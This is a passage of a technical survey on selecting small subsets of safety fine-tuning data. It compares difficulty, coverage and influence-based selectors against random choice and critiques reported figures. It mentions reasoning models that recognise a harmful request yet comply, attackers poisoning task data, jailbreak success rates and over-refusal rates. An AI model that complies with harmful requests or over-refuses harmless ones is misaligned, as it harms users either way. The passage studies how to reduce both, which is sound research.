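An example with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three passes has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of about 0.24. An example that stays at 0.5 has the same confidence but no variability. Selecting for difficulty means keeping examples with low confidence or high variability.

The gradient norm, or GraNd, is the length of the gradient:

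$$\text{GraNd}(x,y) = \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta;\,x,y) \rVert_2$$

A high score means training on this example alone would change the weights a lot. The score ignores the direction of the change, so an example that strengthens refusals and one that weakens them can get the same score.

Two further scores are more complicated. Variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much the model's sensitivity to each word of the input changes during training, with larger changes marking harder examples. Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) measures how much the prompt helps to predict the answer. It requires two trained models, one that saw the prompts and one that saw only the answers:

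$$\text{PVI}(x,y) = \log_2 P_{\text{with prompt}}(y \mid x) - \log_2 P_{\text{without prompt}}(y)$$

An example with a low PVI counts as difficult, which could be misleading for safety data. If most answers in the pool start with the same apology, a model can predict them without seeing the prompt, so the most routine refusals would have a low PVI and look difficult.

### Are hard examples better than random ones?

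*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five difficulty scores (all of the above except GraNd) on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The tasks were three sets of multiple-choice questions that test common sense or reading comprehension, not safety. For each score, the paper compared models trained on the hardest 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the examples with models trained on random subsets of the same sizes.

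Random subsets were competitive at every size and often gave the best results. Among the difficulty scores, variability did best on one set of questions and VoG on the other two. Most selection methods, including random choice, had stopped gaining much accuracy by the time the subset reached half the pool.

Pandia and colleagues suspected that the hardest examples came from only a few regions of the pool. To check, they took the model's internal representation of each example and sorted the examples into clusters of similar ones. Let $P(j)$ be the share of the pool in cluster $j$ and $Q(j)$ the share of the subset in that cluster. They measured the gap between the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

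$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}, \qquad M(j) = \frac{P(j)+Q(j)}{2}$$

If a pool is divided equally between two clusters, a subset with the same division has a divergence of 0. The divergence is about 0.10 if 90% of the subset comes from one cluster, and about 0.22 if all of it does. Because the divergence depends on the number of clusters, Pandia and colleagues averaged it over many choices of that number.

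Random subsets had the lowest average divergence from the pool for every dataset, model and subset size. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets less like the pool generally produced less accurate models.

Part of this correlation probably comes from subset size. The calculation combines subsets ranging from 1% to 75% of the pool, and a larger subset both resembles the pool more closely and trains a better model. A correlation calculated separately at each size would be more convincing. Pandia and colleagues also say they have not shown that coverage causes the better results.

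Their next experiment is stronger evidence against choosing examples by difficulty. They divided the pool into as many clusters as there were places in the subset and took one example from each, so the subset covered the whole pool. Picking that example at random did about as well as ordinary random selection. Picking the most difficult example in each cluster, as measured by perplexity, did no better overall and was sometimes worse at small subset sizes.

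They also tried a more varied pool of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which mixes many kinds of instruction. This table gives OLMo's scores on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and on HumanEval.

| Selector | BBH, 1% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Confidence | 45.2 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Variability | 7.5 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
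| VoG | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |

Training on all 50,000 examples gave scores of 48.5 on BBH and 45.9 on HumanEval. At 1% (500 examples), ranking by perplexity or by variability led to very low scores on both tests. These failures matter for safety fine-tuning, where subsets are often around that size. Smaller differences in the table may be noise. For example, the HumanEval score for random subsets fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the subset grew from 5% to 10% of the pool, then rose again with larger subsets.

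Some difficulty scores also take a lot of computing. Perplexity takes one pass over the pool without any training, but confidence, variability and VoG require the developer to train on the whole pool first. Pandia and colleagues estimate that these three scores take nine times as much computing as perplexity, and that PVI takes eighteen times as much. A developer who has already trained on the whole pool saves no computing time by then selecting a subset, so the subset would have to offer another benefit, such as less over-refusal.

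It isn't clear how far these results apply to safety. Difficulty scores have worked for smaller classifiers, and Pandia and colleagues suggest that this is because such models mainly need to learn the boundary between classes. Safety fine-tuning also has a boundary, between requests to refuse and requests to answer, so difficult examples near it may be more useful than difficult common-sense questions. But safety pools probably contain more mislabelled and ambiguous examples than a well-made set of multiple-choice questions, and difficulty scores tend to select such examples.

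Selecting examples by quality or difficulty may also make a model lose more of its earlier skills as training continues. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, considered a model trained in stages on general instructions, maths, code, reasoning and then safety. Selecting by loss or gradient gave better scores than random choice on the current stage (61.9 and 62.4 against 58.2), but the model then lost more of its earlier skills, with average drops of 8.6 and 9.4 points against 4.8. Selecting by quality had a similar effect, with a drop of 7.5 points. The experiments are stylised and have no separate safety results, so they are only a reason to check whether a selected subset damages what the model learned before.

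### A comparison on toxic text

Li and Wang compared selectors on a task closer to safety, detoxification, which means training a model to produce less toxic text. They used GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and Pythia, which are old, small models (0.8 to 2.8 billion weights) that had not been trained to act as assistants. The test measures how toxic the models' continuations of 50 provocative prompts are, so it doesn't cover refusing requests.

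Li and Wang compared random choice with four selectors, each keeping half of the training data:

- GraNd keeps the examples with the largest gradients.
- CCS gives each example a difficulty score, divides the range of scores into equal intervals and draws the same number of examples from each, so the subset includes easy and hard ones.
- K-Center starts with one example and keeps adding whichever is farthest, by embedding, from everything chosen so far.
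- SAPS, Li and Wang's own method, groups the examples into clusters and keeps those farthest from the centre of each cluster, on the theory that unusual examples correct the model more.

They combined the four models with five training methods, for 20 settings. The table shows toxicity scores for two of the methods, continued training and direct preference optimization (DPO). Continued training trains the model on the desired text. DPO uses pairs of texts and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The second-to-last column gives the number of settings, out of all 20, in which the selector led to lower toxicity than random choice. The last column gives the time the selector took to choose examples for continued training of GPT-2 XL.

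| Training data | Continued training, GPT-2 XL | Continued training, Pythia | DPO, GPT-2 XL | DPO, Pythia | Better than random | Selection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 39.0 | 44.8 | 39.0 | – | – |
| All | 12.8 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 12.2 | – | – |
| Random half | 26.9 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 19.0 | – | 0.1 s |
| GraNd | 18.6 | 35.1 | 41.3 | 19.6 | 6 of 20 | 448 s |
| CCS | 27.7 | 32.9 | 39.5 | 19.8 | 8 of 20 | 4,003 s |
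| K-Center | 10.8 | 32.3 | 37.7 | 19.5 | 7 of 20 | 21 s |
| SAPS | 11.3 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 19.7 | 13 of 20 | 3 s |

GraNd, which ranks examples purely by difficulty, usually did worse than random choice. CCS, which spreads the subset over all levels of difficulty, didn't reliably fix this. Choosing examples this way also took longer than training GPT-2 XL on all the data, which took 3,698 seconds.

Li and Wang conclude that SAPS offers the best balance of results and compute. It takes little compute, but the evidence that it beats random choice is weak. SAPS won 13 of 20 comparisons, which would often happen by chance, and on Pythia, the largest model, random choice won in four of the five settings. With DPO, the only selector in the table that beat random choice was SAPS on GPT-2 XL, by 0.1 points, and using all the data worked much better than using any half. On GPT-Neo, continued training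 on half the data hardly reduced toxicity, which started at 39.7 and ended between 37.8 and 39.8, depending on the selector. Training on the full set reduced it to 32.1.

The results also vary a lot between runs. Pythia's score of 30.7 with a random half has a standard deviation of 14.1. One of Li and Wang's follow-up tests shows how this variation can mislead. Using continued training on GPT-2 XL, they compared subsets of only examples near the cluster centres with subsets of only examples near the edges. Toxicity was 21.8 with central examples and 11.3 with edge examples, which seems to support SAPS. But a random half contains both kinds, so its score should fall between these two, and it was 26.9, higher than both.

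### Scoring the drop in a model's intention to refuse

General difficulty scores measure how hard an answer is to predict, which may have little to do with safety. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models identify a request as harmful while reasoning about it but then comply. They designed a score for this failure.

They detected this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. At each token $j$, the model's state is a vector $h_j$, and the probe estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

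$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^\top h_j + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples of refusals and normal answers, and it classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probability of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff.

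Their selector, Cliff-as-a-judge, ranks examples by the size of the drop. If $I$ is the level the probability reaches during the reasoning and $I'$ is its level at the end, the score is

$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

A request that takes the model from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.8. Yin and colleagues trained two reasoning models, with 8 and 7 billion weights, on the 700 highest-scoring examples of about 40,000 from WildJailbreak. They compared the results with those of a keyword filter and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier. The table gives the ASR on two tests, with the 8-billion-weight model first in each pair.

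| Training set | Examples | ASR on JailbreakBench | ASR on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| All | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
| Keyword filter | about 21,600 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% |
| LlamaGuard filter | about 5,600 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| Cliff-as-a-judge | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

Training on the small set, which has under 2% of the data, achieves most of the safety improvement from full training, and Yin and colleagues describe the two as comparable in safety. But on WildJailbreak, a harder test that uses disguised requests, three times as many attacks succeeded against the larger model as after full training, and six times as many against the smaller one. The models trained on the small set kept slightly more of their general ability, scoring 41.7% and 44.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared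 with 40.7% and 42.9% after full training. The table doesn't include over-refusal rates.

It also has no random subset of 700 for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from selecting by score. Random selection could work well here too. Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a similar reasoning model refuse most harmful requests, and if a model already tends to refuse while it reasons, almost any set of clear refusals might restore that behavior.

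Because the score depends on the model's own reasoning about a request, a developer could choose the requests first and pay for written answers to only those. But the developer would need access to the model's internal states, and the model would have to reason through every request in the pool.

The score can also miss requests whose harm the model never detects. For such a request, the probability of refusal might start at 0.2 and end at 0.1, giving a score of only 0.1. The selector would then favour requests whose harm the model had already detected. Disguised attacks seem especially likely to go undetected, which might help explain why more of them still succeed after training on the 700 examples.

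## Choosing examples to cover the range of harms

Selectors that score examples one at a time can fill a subset with near-copies. Coverage selectors avoid this by keeping an example only if it adds a kind of request that the subset lacks. These methods differ mainly in how they distinguish kinds of requests. The simplest use a list of harm categories, and the most elaborate use patterns inside a language model.

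### Equal quotas for each category

Suppose a pool of 1,000 safety examples has 600 about violence and 20 about self-harm. A random subset of 50 would have about 30 on violence and one on self-harm, and more than a third of such subsets would have none on self-harm. A quota fixes this by taking the same number from every category.

The pool that Pham and colleagues used had no category labels. They gave a language model the definitions of harm categories from earlier work and had it assign one or more to each example. They then compared random choice with several ways of filling equal quotas:

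- Category quotas draw examples at random within each category.
- Refusal quotas do the same, but only from examples in which the answer refuses a harmful prompt.
- Typical examples are those closest to the middle of their category. The selector averages the embeddings of all examples in the category and keeps the examples most similar to that average.
- Typical refusals apply the same rule to refusals of harmful prompts only.
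- Matched refusals don't need labels for the pool. The selector compares each refusal with examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that people have already sorted into 14 kinds of harm, and assigns it to the category it resembles most. It keeps the closest matches in each category.

The table shows the harm score (0 to 4, lower is better) by the number of safety examples added to 20,000 everyday instructions. With no safety examples, the score was 2.37.

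| Strategy | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Category quotas | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Refusal quotas | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Typical examples | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Typical refusals | 2.09 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Matched refusals | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

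The methods barely differ at 50 examples, and there is little left to gain by 1,000, so quotas are most useful in between. At 150 examples, category quotas lower the score from 1.48 with random choice to 1.32, and refusal quotas lower it to 1.19. Random choice would need about 205 examples to match refusal quotas, or roughly 55 more. The ASR on disguised attacks is also highest for random choice, at 27.4%, compared with 23.4% for category quotas and 20.4% for refusal quotas.

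Much of this gain comes from using refusals rather than from balancing the categories. At 100 examples, quotas alone lower the score by 0.02, and restricting the examples to refusals lowers it by a further 0.23. At 150 examples, the reductions are 0.16 from quotas and a further 0.13 from the restriction. There is no comparison with a random draw of refusals without quotas, so we can't tell whether balancing the categories still helps once every example is a refusal.

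Refusals also did better in a second experiment. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 3,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers as refusals, which cost about $0.70. At every size they tried, adding these refusals gave a lower ASR than adding random safe pairs from the same dataset. But the two sets also contained different prompts, so the answers may not explain the whole difference.

Choosing typical examples works better than random choice for small subsets but worse for larger ones. At 100 examples, typical refusals score 1.48 against 1.84 for random choice (lower is better), but at 350 they score 0.90 against 0.75. This is probably because the first few examples near the middle of a category cover the common case, and the next few repeat it. The size of the gap at 350 may be partly due to chance, since each figure for the typical and matched strategies comes from a single run. Chance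 may also explain why matched refusals appear to get worse between 100 and 150 examples. But typical examples that weren't restricted to refusals also did worse than random choice at 350, 500 and 1,000.

The advantage of refusal quotas is more reliable. Pham and colleagues compared them with random choice again on four other models, using 50 and 100 examples, and refusal quotas gave a lower harm score in all eight cases. Most of the differences were between 0.09 and 0.23. All eight comparisons drew on the same small pool, so they are weak evidence of how quotas would do on a different one.

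The paper's abstract reports a reduction in harm of up to 41% from only 0.05% more training data. The 41% matches the single run with 100 matched refusals, which lowered the score from 2.37 to 1.39. But adding 100 examples to 20,000 is an increase of 0.5%. An increase of 0.05% would be 10 examples, fewer than any set in the table. The conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), has the same error. The 41% is also measured against a model with no safety examples, and adding 100 random safety examples already lowers the score by 22%.

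### Clusters and distances

A category such as "fraud" might include fake charities, forged identity papers and tax evasion, yet all the examples chosen to fill its quota could be about just one of these. Clustering finds finer groups without labels. In K-means, the usual method, the developer picks a number of clusters and the algorithm places that many centres among the embeddings. It assigns every example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The selector then keeps one or a few examples from each cluster.

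K-Center works with distances directly. It aims to leave no example in the pool far from the subset. If $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, the goal is to find the subset $S$ of $k$ examples that minimizes the largest gap:

$$\min_{|S|=k}\ \max_{x\in D}\ \min_{s\in S}\ d(x,s)$$

Finding the best subset takes too long for a large pool, so K-Center uses the shortcut described earlier and repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen. If the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest chosen example is at most twice the smallest possible for a subset of that size. However, K-Center tends to pick garbled or mislabelled examples early, because they are often far from everything else.

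Neither method considers whether the examples suit the job the developer is training for. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, combined variety with relevance for a case where an attacker has slipped harmful examples into the task data. Each safety example gets a relevance $q_i$, its highest similarity to any example in the task data. A subset $C$ then gets the score

$$\prod_{i\in C} q_i^{2\beta}\cdot\det(L_C)$$

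where $L_C$ is the table of similarities between the chosen examples, $\det$ is its determinant, and $\beta$ sets the weight on relevance (they used 4). For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, so it is close to 1 for unrelated examples and close to 0 for near-copies. Two examples with relevance 0.95 and similarity 0.9 to each other score about 0.08. Two with a lower relevance of 0.90 but a similarity of only 0.5 score about 0.14, so the more varied pair wins. The selector builds the subset one example at a time, each time adding the one that raises the score most. This took 0.12 seconds once the embeddings were ready.

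Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, and added safety examples equal to 3% of the training data. The average attack success rate over four attacks was 15.9% with random safety examples, 16.5% with the most relevant ones and 9.5% with those chosen by the combined score. In a separate test, they varied only the similarity between the safety examples and the task data. The attack success rate fell from 68.8% at low similarity to 11.4% at fairly high similarity, then rose to 16.6% when the examples were nearly identical in topic. Safety examples chosen only for similarity to the task data seem to cover too little of the range of harms, like Pham's typical refusals.

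These results may not apply to an honest developer with clean data. The task data included the attacker's examples, so a safety example could count as relevant because it resembled the attack rather than the maths. The harmful test prompts came from the same four datasets as the attacks. Chen and colleagues also used a special training method that corrects the model whenever its loss on the safety examples gets too high.

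### Greedy maximum coverage

A prompt can involve several kinds of harm at once, which clusters handle badly because each example belongs to only one. Maximum coverage lists the features each prompt has and looks for the subset that includes as many different features as possible. The features could be harm categories, tags written by a language model, or patterns in a model's internal state. Here is a made-up pool with five prompts and six features:

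| Prompt | Features | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | fraud, hacking, weapons, drugs | 40 |
| B | fraud, hacking, privacy | 12 |
| C | weapons, drugs, self-harm | 10 |
| D | fraud, hacking | 10 |
| E | privacy | 6 |

The greedy algorithm always adds the prompt with the most new features, so it starts with A, which has four. After that, D adds nothing, however well written it is, and B, C and E each add one. If the budget is two prompts and the algorithm breaks the tie by taking B, the subset has five features. The best pair is B and C, which together have all six. The greedy algorithm misses this pair because A has the most features of any single prompt.

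It can't miss by much, though. Let $f(S)$ be the number of features in subset $S$, and let $S^*$ be the best subset of $k$ prompts. The greedy subset $S_g$ always satisfies

$$f(S_g)\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right) f(S^*)\ \approx\ 0.63\, f(S^*)$$

This bound holds because, at any step, adding all $k$ prompts of the best subset would close the gap between the current count and $f(S^*)$. At least one of those prompts must therefore close at least $1/k$ of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of $f(S^*)$, which is less than $1/e$. With two prompts, this fraction is a quarter, so the greedy subset in the example must have at least 4.5 of the six features, which means at least five.

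The guarantee needs several conditions. The empty subset must score zero, and adding an example must never lower the score. The score must also be submodular, which means that an example adds at least as much to a small subset as to a larger one containing it:

$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\ \ge\ f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B)\qquad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B \text{ and } x\notin B$$

Counting features meets all of these conditions. The guarantee also requires that the subset be limited only by its number of examples and that each step take the largest gain available. In *SPICE*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same guarantee to a different score, based on how much information the examples carry about the model's weights. They found that in practice, examples with conflicting gradients limit the gains.

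The guarantee is for a number of features, not for the safety of a model trained on the subset. The model's safety depends on whether the features correspond to the harms that matter.

Plain counting also stops working once the subset contains every feature, because every remaining prompt then adds zero. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) notes that an earlier method based on tags couldn't select 5,000 examples because it ran out of examples with new tags. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, avoid this by giving repeated features a smaller reward instead of none. If the reward were a square root, for example, a feature's total reward would be 1 after one example, 1.41 after two and 2 after four. They also weight examples by quality, because selecting only for novelty can favor rare or noisy examples. They did not test safety,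 but on general instructions, models trained on their 50,000 examples did better than models trained on a random 50,000 or on the full pool of 939,000, at three model sizes.

### LIS: features from inside a model

LIS, the 2,400-example set that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most developed use of greedy coverage for safety data. Its features come from a sparse autoencoder. For each token it reads, a language model produces an internal state, a list of several thousand numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns this list into a much longer one that is almost all zeros but keeps enough information to rebuild the original. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and many features respond to a recognizable topic, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes. Li and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder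 for Llama 3.1 with 131,072 features, of which about 50 are nonzero at each token.

For every prompt in the pool, they recorded which features became active at any token. Many of these have nothing to do with safety, such as features for question marks. To filter them out, Li and colleagues compared how often each feature appears in safety prompts and in the everyday instructions of Alpaca. If the shares are $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$, the feature's score is the difference in log-odds (they also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero):

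$$\text{Score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{1-p_{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{gen}}}{1-p_{\text{gen}}}$$

A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of everyday prompts scores 3.0. A feature active in 60% of safety prompts and 50% of everyday prompts scores only 0.4, although the gap in percentage points is larger. This scoring keeps common words from outranking rare topics.

Every feature with a score above zero counts as safety-related, a loose test that 54,390 of the 77,291 features active in TRIDENT-Edge pass. When Li and colleagues had a language model classify those 54,390 features by their descriptions, only 13.8% were confirmed as safety-related. They also checked the 50 highest-scoring features by hand and found that 40 concern safety. But the selector uses the size of the score only to break ties, so it largely covers general variety in the safety prompts.

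The last step is a greedy choice with a correction for length. Long prompts activate more features, so plain greedy selection would favour them. Li and colleagues divide the number of new features by the number of words:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{new features in } x}{\text{words in } x}$$

A 17-word prompt about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked eighth in the pool because it touches on fraud, legal loopholes and accountability. A 212-word prompt that repeats one request to justify violent protests ranked 18,773rd.

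In the made-up pool above, this rule would choose C (0.30 features per word) and then B (0.25), which happens to be the best pair. But if E were three words long, it would score 0.33 and be chosen first, followed by C, and the subset would have only four features. The $(1-1/e)$ guarantee no longer applies, because the rule doesn't take the largest gain at each step. With a limit on the number of prompts, the rule could in principle fill the subset with very short prompts that have one feature each. Cui and colleagues, who set quotas for length, note that they can't assume the guarantee for their method either.

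### Does LIS's selector beat random choice?

Li and colleagues tested the selector by drawing subsets of 1,200 safety examples from TRIDENT-Core, another version of the TRIDENT pool, and training the same Llama model on each. The table gives the share of unsafe answers. "Simple" tests use open requests for harmful things, and "disguised" tests use prompts meant to get around refusals. "Least coverage" is a control subset chosen to cover as few features as possible.

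| Test | Random | Least coverage | K-means | New features per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| S-Eval, simple | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| S-Eval, disguised | 24.3% | 26.4% | 24.4% | 17.3% |
| SALAD-Bench, simple | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| SALAD-Bench, disguised | 19.7% | 21.8% | 17.8% | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak-Distillation | 21.3% | 20.0% | 19.4% | 16.8% |
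| Average | 13.1% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 8.9% |

The rule beat random choice and K-means on every test, with the largest gains on disguised attacks. It also took less compute time than K-means, at 10.7 milliseconds per example compared with 15.5. Without the division by length, greedy selection did worse than random choice on simple requests.

It is less clear that coverage is the reason. Li and colleagues cite as evidence the poor results of a control that covered as few features as possible. But on average the control did almost exactly as well as random choice, and it did better on three of the six tests. If covering more features made models safer, the control should have done clearly worse than random choice. Length may be part of the explanation, since dividing by word count also changes how long the chosen prompts are. Comparing the rule with random prompts of the same lengths would help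 separate the effects of coverage and length.

The advantage disappeared in the earlier comparison of 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, which used a learning rate ten times as high. Li and colleagues chose the gentler settings for the 1,200-example comparison after trying 108 combinations, partly because those settings made differences between datasets easy to see. That choice is reasonable for comparing selectors, but a developer who uses more aggressive settings may see no benefit. Each subset has only one result, so we don't know how much the random baseline would vary between draws.

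The selector covers more safety features than random choice does. Li and colleagues measured coverage using the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, a stricter list than the one the selector used. The 1,200 safety examples in LIS covered 91.7% of these features, while a random set of the same size covered 70.8%. Whether the extra 21 points matter depends on what the additional, rarer features are and whether the tests contain requests that involve them.

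In Li and colleagues' tests, quite different selections of examples produced similar levels of safety. When they rebuilt all of LIS using the stricter list, the average unsafe rate for Llama was 4.5% instead of 4.4%, but over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1%. In another variation, they trained the sparse autoencoder further on safety text and repeated the process. The new set shared only 914 of its 2,400 examples with LIS, yet the unsafe rate was 4.2%.

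### What the headline score measures

LIS's main claim is that its 2,400 examples give a better balance of safety and helpfulness than much larger sets. The measure is $F_1$, which combines the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate. LIS scores 82.3 on Llama and 87.1 on Qwen, compared with 64.3 and 76.9 for 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge. The separate tests show where the difference comes from:

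| Test | LIS, Llama | Random, Llama | LIS, Qwen | Random, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe answers** | | | | |
| HarmEval | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| S-Eval, simple | 7.6% | 1.8% | 16.3% | 3.9% |
| S-Eval, disguised | 12.5% | 8.1% | 26.2% | 13.4% |
| SALAD-Bench, simple | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| SALAD-Bench, disguised | 3.2% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| Jailbreak-Distillation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
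| **Over-refusal** | | | | |
| XSTest | 34.8% | 56.4% | 18.8% | 33.6% |
| FalseReject | 10.5% | 44.5% | 8.9% | 30.0% |
| EvoRefuse | 51.9% | 72.9% | 33.5% | 65.8% |
| PHTest | 27.7% | 67.7% | 14.2% | 42.0% |
| OKTest | 13.7% | 18.9% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

LIS cuts over-refusal by more than half on some tests, but both Llama and Qwen are safer on five of the six harm tests when trained on the random subset instead. On the sixth, Llama is equally safe with either subset and Qwen is slightly safer with LIS. On S-Eval's simple requests, both models gave about four times as many unsafe answers after training on LIS.

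Both effects come mainly from LIS's over-refusal half, which has no counterpart in the random TRIDENT subset. To build that half, Li and colleagues chose 1,200 starting prompts with the same greedy rule, then had one model rewrite each prompt until a safety classifier flagged it but another model still judged it harmless. One rewritten prompt is a question about how to cover scratches from a broken bracelet with make-up so that nobody mistakes them for self-harm. A language model also wrote the answers. A professional reviewer approved 91% of a sample of 200 prompts.

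Training on either kind of example alone gave a lower $F_1$ score than training on the combined set. With only the selected safety examples, the Llama model was safe but refused more than half of the harmless prompts, and its $F_1$ score was 60.3. With only 2,400 over-refusal examples, it refused just 18.1% of the harmless prompts, but its average unsafe rate was 27.4% and its $F_1$ score was 77.0.

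So the main result is good evidence for including over-refusal examples but weak evidence for the selector. A fairer test would combine LIS's over-refusal half with 1,200 random TRIDENT-Edge examples. If that set also scored about 82, a developer could skip the sparse autoencoder for the safety half. The over-refusal gains may also be smaller on prompts unlike the training data. Li and colleagues modelled their rewriting process on FalseReject, and the refusal rate fell most, in relative terms, on the FalseReject test. The improvement was much smaller on OKTest's hand-written prompts.

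### When the pool lacks what the model needs

No selector can cover a harm that is missing from the pool. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find and fill such gaps. They list the task-relevant features that appear in a large reference collection but not in the training set, and have a language model write examples for each missing feature. They keep only the examples that activate the feature strongly. A model trained on 2,000 of these examples followed instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method. The correlation between coverage of the relevant features and performance was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Their tasks included detecting toxic text but not refusing harmful requests.

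A pool can also cover every topic but contain too few ways of asking. *Submodular Optimization for Minimal Augmentation in Robust Language Model Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses greedy selection to choose a small number of augmentations, which are transformations that turn existing safety examples into new ones. It models the gain in robustness as a submodular score, because each transformation should fix a different weakness and a second one of the same kind should add little. It also spreads safety cues over different positions in the answers to make refusals harder to undo. The method substantially reduced harmful answers in several open models.

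The guarantee requires a stronger assumption here than it does for counting features. A feature count is submodular by definition, but two transformations might help only when combined, so the second would add more than the first, which violates submodularity. The guarantee therefore applies to real models only to the extent that the paper describes their robustness accurately.

The paper starts from the premise that safety training is elastic, meaning that even slight further fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour, and that the pull is stronger when the safety set is smaller. Two models trained on 1,000 and 20,000 safety examples could then be equally safe at first, but the one trained on 1,000 would lose its refusals sooner when someone fine-tuned it for another job. The comparisons that favour refusal quotas and LIS would not have detected this, because they involved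 no further fine-tuning.

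## Choosing safety examples by their predicted effect on training

An influence score estimates how training on one example would change the model's loss on a small target set, such as a few dozen harmful requests paired with the refusals a developer wants. A selector that uses this score keeps the examples that should lower that loss most. The score is meant to distinguish kinds of request the model already refuses from kinds it still answers, whereas a coverage selector gives both equal credit if they are new.

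### From influence functions to a dot product

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it. For a pool of 10,000 examples, that would take 10,000 extra training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. Take a fully trained model and imagine giving candidate $z$ a slightly larger weight in the training loss, larger by $\varepsilon$. After retraining, the loss on a target example $z'$ would change by about

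$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the training loss curves along every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so developers can only approximate it, and even the approximations take a lot of compute.

A cheaper score leaves out $H$ and considers a single training step. A plain step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, which changes the target loss by about

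$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z';\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(z') \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights and the target refusal has the gradient (2, 1). Candidate A has the gradient (1, 2), so the dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step on A lowers the target loss by about 0.04. Candidate B has the gradient (−2, 1), so the dot product is −3 and a step on B raises the target loss by about 0.03.

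The classical formula can give a different result. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the inverse Hessian divides the first product by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. A then gets 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and B gets −1 + 1 = 0, so the formula predicts that B is neutral over a whole training run, even though the one-step estimate predicts that it is harmful.

### LESS

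Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, built the standard selector of this kind. A developer supplies a few examples of a skill, and LESS searches a large pool for training examples with similar gradients:

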